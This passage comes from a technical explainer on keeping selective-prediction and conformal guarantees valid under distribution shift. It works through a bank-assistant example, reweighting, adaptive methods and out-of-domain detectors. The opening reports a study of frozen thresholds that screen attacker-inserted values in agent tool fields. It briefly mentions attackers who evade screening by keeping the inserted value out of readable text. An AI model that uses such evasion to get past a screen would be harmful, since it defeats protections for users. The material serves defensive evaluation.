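Violations under frozen thresholds increased only weakly with the measured distance, with a correlation of 0.19 for a single threshold and 0.10 for fixed thresholds set separately for each role. The paper reports that the violation rate under the role-specific thresholds exceeded a 2% limit once the distance passed about 0.41, where the theory allows a rate of up to 43%. It also reports that the rate under the same kind of threshold stayed within 1% throughout a test with steadily increasing noise, which is hard to reconcile with the rate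 exceeding 2% earlier. In the noise test, the rate under the single threshold rose from 1.7% to 5.7%.

In another test, thresholds were calibrated on three of four groups of tools (banking, office work, Slack and travel) and applied to the fourth. Holding out each group in turn for six language models gave 24 conditions.

| Threshold, frozen before the new tools | Conditions within the 2% limit | Worst violation rate | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
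|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One threshold, conformal risk control | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| Fixed threshold for each role | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| Conformal risk control for each role | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

Conformal risk control alone didn't make a threshold transfer, since the version with a single threshold did worst. The version with a threshold for each role succeeded everywhere, but it interfered with 42% of harmless fields, so it may have succeeded largely because it intervened so often. Rahman and colleagues state that the certificate from the three calibration groups does not extend to the fourth. The 24 successes are evidence about the tools and attacks tested, and a different attack can cause failures. When attackers avoided leaving the inserted value in readable text, a single frozen threshold averaged 4.8% violations and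 reached 60% in the worst case.

### Coverage lost over time and between hospitals

To isolate the effect of drift, Barber and colleagues used conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target to predict electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. It covered 85.2% of the true values when the data came in their real order and 89.9% when the same records were randomly shuffled, so the loss of coverage came from the order of the data.

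Larger changes in the data can reduce coverage much more. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models on a company's supply-chain records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on records from after July 2020. Each of the eight tasks had at least 35,000 calibration records, so small samples can't explain the results. The table shows five of the tasks, again with a 90% target.

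| What the model predicts | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The tasks covered the same months, and their coverage in the calibration period did little to predict which would fail. The models for sales group and shipping conditions relied mainly on the sales document number, whose values hardly overlapped between the training and test periods. A random split can't expose this kind of shortcut. A comparison using only records from before the pandemic showed far smaller losses of coverage.

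Lee found that the share of a model's reliance that falls on its most important input predicted lost coverage well across 16 tasks, but only weakly for neural networks. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight supply-chain tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to how much coverage each task lost. In the worst tasks, the prediction sets shrank as coverage collapsed, so someone watching only their size would have thought the model was becoming more certain.

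Moving a model between hospitals can reduce coverage just as much. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five models for detecting kidney disease had 80% to 98% coverage on test patients from their original dataset, but 21% to 25% on patients from a second dataset. Picking one of the two possible answers at random would have achieved 50%.

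A study of deaths from sepsis, *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), tested models on four groups of patients that had supplied no calibration data. Models that summarised gene activity by biological pathway averaged 91% coverage, while those that used individual genes fell well short of the 90% target. Recalibrating with labelled patients from the new group brought coverage to nearly 90% for both kinds of model.

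## Which guarantees can be restored, and at what cost?

The bank can restore its guarantee by labelling phone requests and calibrating again, which worked for the sepsis models. The proofs then apply unchanged to phone customers. But staff have to label those requests first, and customers are already calling. Other repairs replace some or all of the new labels with an assumption about how the new requests differ from the old ones, and their guarantees fail if the assumption is wrong.

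### Weighting the calibration requests

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct and only the mix of requests is wrong. The bank can correct the mix with the density ratio, which is how much more common a request is in use than in the calibration population:

$$r(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,000 calibration requests are short and 200 are long, but after the phone line opens only 20% of new requests are short. Dividing each type's new share by its calibration share gives a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for short requests and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for long ones. With these weights, the short requests count as 200 and the long ones as 800, which matches the new mix. The table shows the effect on coverage at three cutoffs.

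| Cutoff | Short requests covered | Long requests covered | Coverage, old mix | Coverage, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.85 | 98% | 80% | 94.4% | 83.6% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 89% | 97.0% | 91.0% |

Without weights, a bank that wants 90% coverage picks a threshold of 0.70 and gets 75% coverage. With weights, it picks 0.95. Its prediction sets then include every intent with a probability of at least 0.05 instead of 0.30, so staff have more candidates to choose from.

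Tibshirani and colleagues turned this idea into an exact guarantee in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). For a new request $x$, the cutoff is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i \le q} r(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(X_j) + r(x)} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $S_i$ is the score of calibration request $X_i$. The extra $r(x)$ in the denominator stands for the new request's own score, which the method treats as infinitely high. If every ratio is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

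In the example, the calibration weights add up to 1,000. If a new request has a ratio above about 111, its weight is more than 10% of the combined total, so no cutoff reaches 90% and the set has to contain all four intents. A kind of request that never occurs in the calibration population has an infinite ratio and always gets the full set. The bank learns nothing from such a set, and for the freeze request, even the full set doesn't contain the correct intent.

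The same weights work for accepted error. Suppose the policy accepts 640 of the short requests, with 13 errors, and 100 of the long ones, with 10 errors. The plain error rate is 23/740, or 3.1%. The weighted one is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 13 + 4 \times 10}{0.25 \times 640 + 4 \times 100} = \frac{43.25}{560} \approx 7.7\%$$

Ten errors on long requests now account for nearly the whole estimate, so it is less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 308, so the correction reduces the bank's effective sample size by more than two thirds.

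*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that weights can also extend conformal risk control to shifted data. Its main result concerns losses that can increase as the threshold rises, which the original method can't handle. If there is no shift and the bank picks from a fixed list of 100 thresholds whose last entry is safe, 10,000 calibration examples keep the expected loss within 1.8 percentage points of the target.

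### Estimating the weights for text

The bank doesn't know the density ratio, but it can estimate it without new labels. It trains a second classifier to tell phone requests from typed ones, then converts the classifier's probability $p(x)$ that a request came by phone into a ratio:

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} \times \frac{n_{\text{typed}}}{n_{\text{phone}}}$$

With 10,000 typed requests and 2,000 phone requests, a probability of 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.67 × 5, or 3.3.

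This works poorly on raw text, where almost every message is unique. If phone transcripts contain "um" and typed requests never do, the classifier can separate them perfectly, and the ratios go to zero or infinity. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and estimate the ratios from these embeddings.

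Embeddings typically have 384 to 1,024 numbers, still enough to make the ratios very uneven. A new prompt can then outweigh all the calibration examples and receive a prediction set that contains every possible answer. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues replace $r(x)$ in the denominator with a constant, by default the largest weight in the calibration set. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, they report more reliable coverage than with the ordinary method, especially when the shift is large.

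The constant makes the sets more useful on average but removes the safeguard of returning the full set to signal an unfamiliar input. In the bank's example the constant would be 4, so a request with a true ratio of 500 would get the same cutoff as any other long request. The method also needs embeddings that separate requests with different answers. "Please freeze my card" and "please block my card, I've lost it" may well have similar embeddings, in which case the calibration data would seem to cover the freeze request when they don't.

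### When only the class frequencies change

In label-prior shift, the weights depend on the correct label instead of the request. If lost-card requests rise from 5% of all requests to 40%, each one in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8, and every other request gets 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63.

The bank can estimate the new share from the assistant's own predictions, a technique called black-box shift estimation. Suppose that in testing the assistant predicted "lost card" for 90% of real lost cards and 2% of everything else. If it now predicts "lost card" for 37.2% of requests, the new share $q$ satisfies $0.9q + 0.02(1-q) = 0.372$, so $q$ is 40%. The calculation assumes that requests within each intent haven't changed. If the extra predictions came from customers who want to freeze a card, the bank would wrongly conclude that more people are losing cards.

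*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this repair affects precision and the share of requests accepted on CLINC150, Larson and colleagues' dataset of 150 intents and out-of-scope requests. The experiments used five trained models, with 30 repetitions each, and a default target of 90% precision, meaning that at most 10% of accepted predictions may be wrong. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the old policy's precision was 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact class frequencies raised precision to 93.5%, with 45.5% of requests accepted. With ratios estimated by a classifier, the policy accepted 68.7% of requests, but its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

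One drawback of the reweighting method used by Priye and colleagues is that it discards calibration data. It keeps each example with a probability proportional to its weight. If 6.25% of the calibration requests are out-of-scope, as in their evaluation pool, the weights are 4.8 for those and 0.75 for the rest. The method can keep all the out-of-scope requests but only about 16% of the others, which leaves 208 of every 1,000.

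They also simulated conditional-outcome shift by turning a share of confident, correct predictions into errors without changing the requests. Density ratios can't help here because every ratio is 1. At a severity of 5%, recalibration with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the acceptance rate was 51.7%, roughly half the previous rate. At 10%, it never certified a threshold. That isn't surprising with a 10% error limit, because when a tenth of confident predictions are wrong, raising the threshold does little to lower the error rate.

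### Preparing for a range of shifts

The bank can assume a limit on the shift instead of estimating it, and plan for the worst case within that limit. If no kind of request becomes more than $B$ times as common, the new miss rate is at most $B$ times the old one. With $B = 4$ and a 90% target, the bank needs 97.5% coverage on the old requests. That is close to the 97.0% from density-ratio weighting in the example, because the misses there were concentrated among the requests that became more common. The bank has to use the larger sets even if its phone line never becomes popular.

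Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, applies a worst-case limit to an acceptance policy. The measured share of all requests that are accepted and wrong, $\hat R(\tau)$, has to leave room for a shift of size $\varepsilon$ and for sampling error:

$$\hat R(\tau) + \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha$$

Here $K$ is the number of candidate thresholds and $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. With 10,000 calibration requests, 20 thresholds and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is 1.7 percentage points. For a 5% limit, the bank can accept a threshold with measured errors on at most 3.3% of requests if it assumes no shift, but only 1.3% if it allows for $\varepsilon = 2\%$. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, which Basu suggests for changes such as adding a new intent, no threshold passes.

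Because each prediction counts as 1 or 0, Basu's measure of shift is the change in the error rate. The guarantee is therefore that the error stays below 5% if it rises by no more than $\varepsilon$. A stricter target gives the same protection and requires the same guess about how much margin to leave.

### Adjusting the cutoff as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), make no assumption about the shift but require labels throughout. Their method starts from the target miss rate $\alpha$ and keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which it uses to build the set for request $t$. Once the right answer is known, the method updates it:

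$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.001.

Adding up the updates over $T$ requests gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

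The working rate can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every answer and can't miss, so the rate rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and has to miss, so the rate falls. If the bank starts at 10%, the absolute value of the right-hand side is therefore at most about $91/T$. After 1,000 requests, the average miss rate could still be nine percentage points off the target, but after 10,000 it is within one point, whatever the customers did.

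Like the earlier coverage guarantees, this average can hold even when one group always gets wrong sets. Suppose every tenth request comes by phone and always gets a wrong set, while typed requests always get a right one. The nine right sets undo the change that each wrong set makes to the working rate, so the rate keeps returning to the same value and the method never helps phone customers. The argument also requires that a set of all the answers can't miss, which is false for unknown-class inputs. If 15% of customers wanted to freeze a card, the sets would keep growing but the miss rate could never fall to 10%.

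The bank can avoid the second problem by updating its acceptance threshold in the same way. It raises the threshold by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ after each accepted error and lowers it by $\gamma\alpha$ after every other request. When the threshold is above 1, the bank defers every request and so makes no errors, even on unknown classes. If the threshold starts at 0.9 and $\gamma = 0.01$, then by the same sum, accepted errors as a share of all requests exceed the bank's limit by at most $11/T$.

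That still doesn't protect the next customer. With a 2% limit, each error raises the threshold by 0.0098. If one customer after another asks for a freeze and each request gets a confidence of 0.97, the bank cancels eight cards before the threshold passes 0.97. The bank also has to find out about each error for the threshold to rise. Deferred requests need no label for this update, but accepted ones do, and if staff check every accepted request, none are handled automatically.

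### Deferring where the old labels leave the answer open

PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses labelled examples from the old population and only unlabelled ones from the new population. It places no limit on how the mix of inputs changes, but it requires a single rule from a known class to give the right answers in both populations.

Goel and colleagues extend the approach to sequences of actions, but their construction is easiest to follow for a single decision. The learner keeps every rule in the class that fits all the labelled examples and picks one of these rules to make predictions. It then uses the unlabelled examples to choose a few of the remaining rules as validators. The policy accepts a prediction only if every validator makes the same prediction.

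The rules "mentions my card and wants something done" and "has lost the card" fit the bank's records equally well. If one makes the predictions and the other is a validator, their outputs differ on the freeze request, so the policy defers it regardless of the assistant's confidence of 0.97.

Using every surviving rule as a validator could make the policy defer far too often. A few validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose the correct rule and $K$ validators are all drawn at random from the surviving rules. The policy lets an error through only if the correct rule disagrees with the prediction and no validator does. Each of the $K+1$ draws is equally likely to be the only one that disagrees, so the probability that it's the correct rule is at most $1/(K+1)$, or 5% with 19 validators. The correct rule isn't actually a random draw, but Goel and colleagues use the minimax theorem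 from game theory to show that the learner can draw validators in a way that achieves this bound for every surviving rule, averaged over the unlabelled examples.

This method guarantees that the policy rarely defers on the old population and that accepted errors are a small share of all requests in the new one. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, keeping both rates below $\epsilon$ takes $\ln|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of rules in the class. For a million rules and $\epsilon = 5\%$, that's about 5,500 of each. These guarantees don't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because the policy can defer every request on which the two possible worlds differ.

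Nothing limits how often the policy defers new requests, though, and it may defer them all if they're unlike anything in the records. As with conformal risk control, the error limit is a share of all requests, so the error rate among accepted requests can be much higher.

The assumption about the rules is also strong. Goel and colleagues show that if the same request can have different right answers on different occasions, the number of labelled examples has to grow at least as fast as $1/\epsilon^3$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. Finding the surviving rules and choosing among them is computationally hard, and for a large neural network there's no short list of rules to search. If the bank moves standing orders to another team, no single rule is right for both periods and the basic guarantee no longer applies.

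### Certifying a minimum acceptance rate

The bank may also want a guaranteed minimum acceptance rate, as in Yu and Liu's certificate, that holds on shifted data too. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is possible under covariate shift. Its procedure either certifies a threshold for both the error rate among accepted requests and the acceptance rate, or refuses to certify one. It checks the error rate with weighted labels from the old population and the acceptance rate with only unlabelled requests from the new one.

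The difficulty depends on how close the demand is to what the model can do. If the best threshold could accept 65% of phone requests within the error limit and the bank demands 60%, the slack is 5 percentage points. The smallest slack $s$ that the procedure can certify is roughly

$$s \approx \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{m}} + \frac{\rho}{\kappa}$$

where $\beta$ is the minimum acceptance rate, $n$ the number of labelled old requests and $m$ the number of unlabelled new ones. $\kappa$ measures how far the error rate on the last few requests the policy could accept exceeds the limit, and $\rho$ is the error in the estimated density ratios. The first two terms mean that half the slack takes four times the data. In a simulation designed to test this, the labelled data needed grew as the slack to the power of −2.002.

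If the bank knows only that no request becomes more than $B$ times as common, where $B$ is at least 2, more data can't guarantee a certificate. Liu and colleagues prove this for an error limit of 50% and a minimum acceptance rate of 50%. For any number of examples, there is a case with 25 points of slack in which every procedure whose guarantees hold issues no certificate at least half the time. To avoid this, they assume that the inputs fall into groups fixed in advance, such as short and long requests, and that the density ratio is constant within each group.

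Tests of the procedure covered 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 repetitions each. The table's bottom two rows give the total number of examples needed in one of those settings.

| | Ratios known | Ratios estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Settings with a certificate | 583 | 8 |
| Examples before the first certificates | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Examples before it always certified | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |

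Neither version issued a false certificate, but estimating the ratios took up to 128 times as much data. The two versions also differ in other details, so that factor is an upper limit on the increase due to estimation alone. The amount of data needed also rises with the number of groups. Given about a million examples, the procedure always certified a threshold with four groups, 72% of the time with eight, and never with sixteen.

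One simpler alternative, using the estimated ratios as if they were exact, produced certificates in all 1,024 settings, but in 662 of them the guarantees failed significantly more often than allowed. Another, a worst-case method, certified nothing. Effective sample size was a poor guide to how much data the procedure needed, with a rank correlation of 0.03 in one family of simulations. A related quantity that counts only accepted requests had a correlation of 0.94, so uneven weights matter mainly among the requests that the policy accepts.

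On real data, Liu and colleagues calibrated on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, and applied the procedure to NewsQA, which uses news articles. They required at most 10% error and at least 60% acceptance. The procedure refused in all 1,000 trials for each of two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Labels from NewsQA later showed that refusing was reasonable. At a 10% error rate, the first model could accept an estimated 5% of questions and the second 21%, so no amount of calibration data would have helped. Treating the estimated ratios as exact produced a certificate for Llama in 99.9% of trials, but the actual error rate was 28%.

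The refusals don't show that the groups were well chosen. Liu and colleagues also simulated a case in which the density ratio varied within groups and correlated with errors. The procedure then issued false certificates, and nothing in the data it used revealed the problem.

### A threshold for each known population

If the bank has labels from several populations, it can certify a threshold for each and route every request to the population that request most resembles. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built around open language models that choose from a list of options. The system compares a request's embedding with examples from each known population. If the request is far from all of them, the system applies the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on two deliberately different datasets.

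Each certificate holds for future requests from its own population, with 90% confidence. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and instead report how often the system exceeded its target. They trained each of two Qwen3 models three times and used nine shifted test sets, which included new topics, changed class frequencies and reworded options. This gives 27 tests per model, which aren't independent because they share questions. The table shows how many tests exceeded a 10% target.

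| Acceptance policy | Tests over target, 0.6B model | Tests over target, 4B model | Accepted, 0.6B | Accepted, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, one threshold | 15 | 5 | 43% | 56% |
| Learned confidence score, one threshold | 5 | 3 | 38% | 56% |
| Full system with routing | 4 | 6 | 33% | 60% |
| Full system's score, stricter threshold for all | 3 | 2 | 33% | 53% |

Most of the small model's improvement came from the better confidence score, which also uses the gap between the top two options and the number of options. Routing made almost no difference, because the stricter threshold was often the same as the ordinary one. Applying the stricter threshold to every input worked best, but Saeed and colleagues found that rule only after seeing the results and want it confirmed on new data.

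When the target was 5%, the full system accepted none of the shifted inputs with the small model and 1.4% with the larger one. On two of the test sets, 30% to 60% of the answers in the small model's most confident 5% were wrong, so hardly any threshold could have made it both safe and useful there. The system also accepted about 60% of the questions from which the researchers had removed the right option, so all of those answers were wrong.

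Each additional population needs its own labels. Priye and colleagues calculate how many are needed to certify that the error rate on accepted inputs is within a 10% limit. If the true rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 accepted calibration examples for an 80% chance of certification. With fifty groups and the same overall failure probability of 5%, each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407, or about 670,000 in total.

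### What each repair needs

| Repair | Assumption | Data needed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating with fresh labels | Future inputs resemble the newly labelled ones | Labels from the new population | Errors before the labels arrive, and any later shift |
| Density-ratio weighting | Covariate shift, with ratios known or well estimated | Old labels, unlabelled new inputs | Inputs absent from calibration, and errors in the ratios |
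| Label-prior reweighting | Each class looks the same as before | Old labels, new class frequencies or an estimate of them | New kinds of request within a class, and unknown classes |
| Worst-case threshold or set | The shift stays within a stated limit | Old labels | The limit is a guess, and a generous one can rule out every threshold |
| Adaptive conformal inference | None about the shift, but the full set of answers must include the right one | A label after every prediction | The next input, and groups that always get wrong sets |
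| PQ learning | One rule from a known class is right in both populations | Old labels, unlabelled new inputs | No limit on deferrals, and hard to compute for large models |
| Certificate with a minimum acceptance rate | Covariate shift, with constant ratios within preset groups | Old labels, unlabelled new inputs, often in very large numbers | Frequent refusals, and false certificates if the groups are wrong |
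| Separate threshold for each population | Each input comes from a known population and the system routes it correctly | Labels from every population | No guarantee for unseen populations |

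## Can out-of-domain inputs be caught before the threshold is applied?

The bank can check whether a request looks familiar before it uses the confidence score. An out-of-domain detector gives each request a familiarity score and defers those that score too low, so only the rest reach the acceptance policy. The check needs no labels from the new population, so the bank can use it from the phone line's first day. It works well on requests that have little in common with the old ones, but it often misses those that closely resemble the old ones, such as the freeze request.

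### Four familiarity scores

Researchers usually set a detector's cutoff using only familiar data. *MM++* (2026), for example, sets it so that 95% of familiar images pass. A standard measure of a detector is the share of outside inputs that also pass at this cutoff, here called its pass rate. Lower is better. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random outside one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses at random.

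The simplest familiarity score is the highest class probability, $\hat p$. It misses any out-of-domain input for which the model gives one class a high probability, such as the freeze request, where $\hat p$ was 0.97.

The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)$$

The freeze request had logits of 6, 2, 1 and 1, which give an energy score of 6.03. Subtracting 5 from all four leaves the confidence at 0.97 but lowers the energy score to 1.03. A request that matches no intent well can therefore get a low energy score even if one logit is much larger than the rest. The score misses outside inputs that produce large logits. If "my card" adds to the logit for "lost card", a message that repeats it five times gets a higher energy score than one that mentions it once.

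Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's internal representation $h(x)$ is from the average representation $\mu_k$ of the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \min_k\, (h(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the representations normally vary around their class averages. A deviation of 5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1 adds 25 to the distance, but the same deviation along a direction with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 0.25. The formula treats each class as a single oval cloud. If lost-card requests form two separate clusters, an odd request halfway between them is close to the class average and passes.

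Nearest-neighbour distance avoids that assumption by comparing the input with individual stored examples. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, average the distance from an input's embedding $e(x)$ to its $k$ nearest reference examples $x_j$:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x_j \in \mathcal{N}_k(x)} \lVert e(x) - e(x_j) \rVert_2$$

This score misses an outside request that is close to a few stored ones. For example, "Please freeze my card" may be very close to "please block my card, I've lost it". The score can also flag a legitimate request because few stored requests are similar to it.

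Both distances fail if the representation leaves out the features that distinguish out-of-domain inputs from the training data. Out-of-domain inputs are also harder to detect when they share shortcut features with the training data. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports near-perfect detection of out-of-domain images that lack these shortcut features, and treats images that have them as the harder problem.

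### Results on near and far data

Out-of-domain inputs are called "far" if they differ clearly from the in-domain data and "near" if they resemble them. When the in-domain data are CIFAR-10's small photographs, the OpenOOD protocol used in *MahaVar* (2026) counts handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far, and photographs from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near.

Near data remain difficult for current detectors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its outside images from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It tests 21 detectors on several networks, and the lowest pass rate for any pairing of detector and network is 64.4%. The pass rate also depends heavily on the choice of outside data. For one ImageNet network in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), energy's pass rate ranges from 12.6% on the easiest of five test sets to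 71.2% on the hardest.

The best detector also changes with the network and the task. In the same paper, energy has a lower average pass rate than highest probability on the small network ResNet-18 (69% against 75%), but a higher one on the larger ConvNeXt-B (87% against 63%). *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that nearest-neighbour distance did best on near and far data in an OpenOOD comparison. In *MahaVar*, a variant of Mahalanobis distance does best on all the near ImageNet test sets and two of the three far ones.

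Yet distances did badly on three medical image datasets in *MARVEL* (2026). With networks trained by the paper's own method, nearest-neighbour distance had pass rates of 72% to 91%, compared with 21% to 41% for highest probability. A bank therefore has little reason to expect the detector that ranks first on ImageNet to rank first on customer requests.

On some tasks, all the standard detectors fail. *MOOD* (2026) tests them in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector trained without outside examples had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance. Current detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between deferring at random and deferring perfectly.

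### Outside questions that the model gets right

Deferring every unfamiliar input can also be wasteful. Many of the bank's phone customers will have one of the four intents, and the assistant will often choose correctly. A pure detector would send these requests to staff just because they came from a new source.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of five other datasets, such as NewsQA. The model was right on 81% of SQuAD questions and on 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the dataset. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% on the others, so a single threshold accepted too many answers to questions from outside SQuAD.

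Kamath and colleagues then trained a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. Its inputs were the first model's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a known outside dataset. The outside dataset in the test was always a different one. The table averages the results over all 20 pairings of known and test datasets.

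| Method | Questions answered at 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained to recognise SQuAD questions | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Highest probability, with known outside data added to the answering model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known outside data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
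| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The detector did worst because it couldn't identify which out-of-domain questions the model would answer correctly. At 80% accuracy, the calibrator achieved more than two thirds of its gain without any out-of-domain data. Out-of-domain examples added another 2.4 percentage points, even though they came from a different source than the test questions.

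These figures use whichever threshold gives 80% accuracy on the test mixture, which a user couldn't know in advance. The 80% is also an average across sources, and the calibrator's accepted answers were right 89% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 60% of the time on outside ones.

The calibrator did not solve the problem of near misses either. When Kamath and colleagues tested it on questions that look like SQuAD's but have no answer in the passage, it scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common response.

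### Why one score seldom does both jobs

Later work on images combined the goals of deferring likely errors on in-domain inputs and deferring out-of-domain inputs, which researchers had mostly studied separately. Xia and Bouganis show in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that progress on one goal can hurt the other.

A detector's AUROC improves when familiar inputs get higher scores, even those the model misclassifies, but the bank wants those errors to get low scores. Xia and Bouganis found this conflict when using energy as the score for a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Energy separated outside images from familiar ones better than the highest class probability did, because it scored misclassified familiar images closer to correctly classified ones. It was no better at separating correct predictions from outside images,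 and it was worse at separating them from errors.

Their method, SIRC, keeps the softmax score and adds a second score $s$ computed from the network's internal features. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ on familiar data, the default version defers an input when this quantity is too large:

$$(1-\hat p)\left(1 + \exp\left(-\frac{s-(\mu-3\sigma)}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

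For a typical input, with $s = \mu$, the second factor is 1.05 and has almost no effect. When $s$ is six standard deviations below the mean, the factor is about 21, so a request with a confidence of 0.97 is treated like a typical one with a confidence of 0.40. But because the factor multiplies $1-\hat p$, it has little effect when confidence is almost 1. A request equally far below the mean with a confidence of 0.9999 would still rank with typical ones at 0.998.

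Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the best possible rule from costs. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the weight on deferring a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ the weight on accepting an outside one, and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ the weight on accepting a familiar input and getting it wrong. The weights also reflect how common outside inputs are and how many inputs the user can afford to defer. If $p(x)$ is the true probability of the most likely class for a familiar input $x$, the rule defers when

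$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-p(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The ratio compares how likely $x$ is among outside inputs with how likely it is among familiar ones. If $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, only the first term remains and the rule becomes Chow's threshold on confidence. If $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, only the ratio remains and the rule becomes a pure detector of outside inputs.

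Suppose the bank sets both $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ to 0.1. A request that never occurs among outside customers needs a confidence of at least 0.875. One that is half as likely among outside customers as among familiar ones needs about 0.94. The bank defers any request that is more likely among outside customers than among familiar ones, whatever its confidence. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the freeze request had an ideal confidence of 0.997, although only one in a billion lost-card customers would write it. If one in a million outside customers would write it, the request is about 4,000 times as likely among outside customers as among familiar ones, so the bank would defer it.

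No fixed threshold on the highest probability can reproduce this rule, because $\hat p$ contains no information about $P_{\text{out}}$. Narasimhan and colleagues show that such a threshold can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions.

The bank doesn't know the ratio either. Their method can replace it with an existing detector's score, or estimate it using unlabelled data that mix familiar and outside inputs. They prove that the extra loss from using estimates is at most four times the combined average error in the class probabilities and in a rescaled version of the ratio. If the detector gives the freeze request the same score as ordinary lost-card requests, the combined rule accepts it too.

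### What calibration on familiar data can promise

The bank can prove a limit on how many familiar requests its detector defers. Wang and colleagues do this for a system that translates instructions for robots into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. They fix a reference set, then compute the nearest-neighbour distance $D$ for $m$ separate calibration instructions and for the new one. If $r$ of the calibration instructions have a distance at least as large as the new one's, the new instruction gets the p-value

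$$p = \frac{r+1}{m+1}$$

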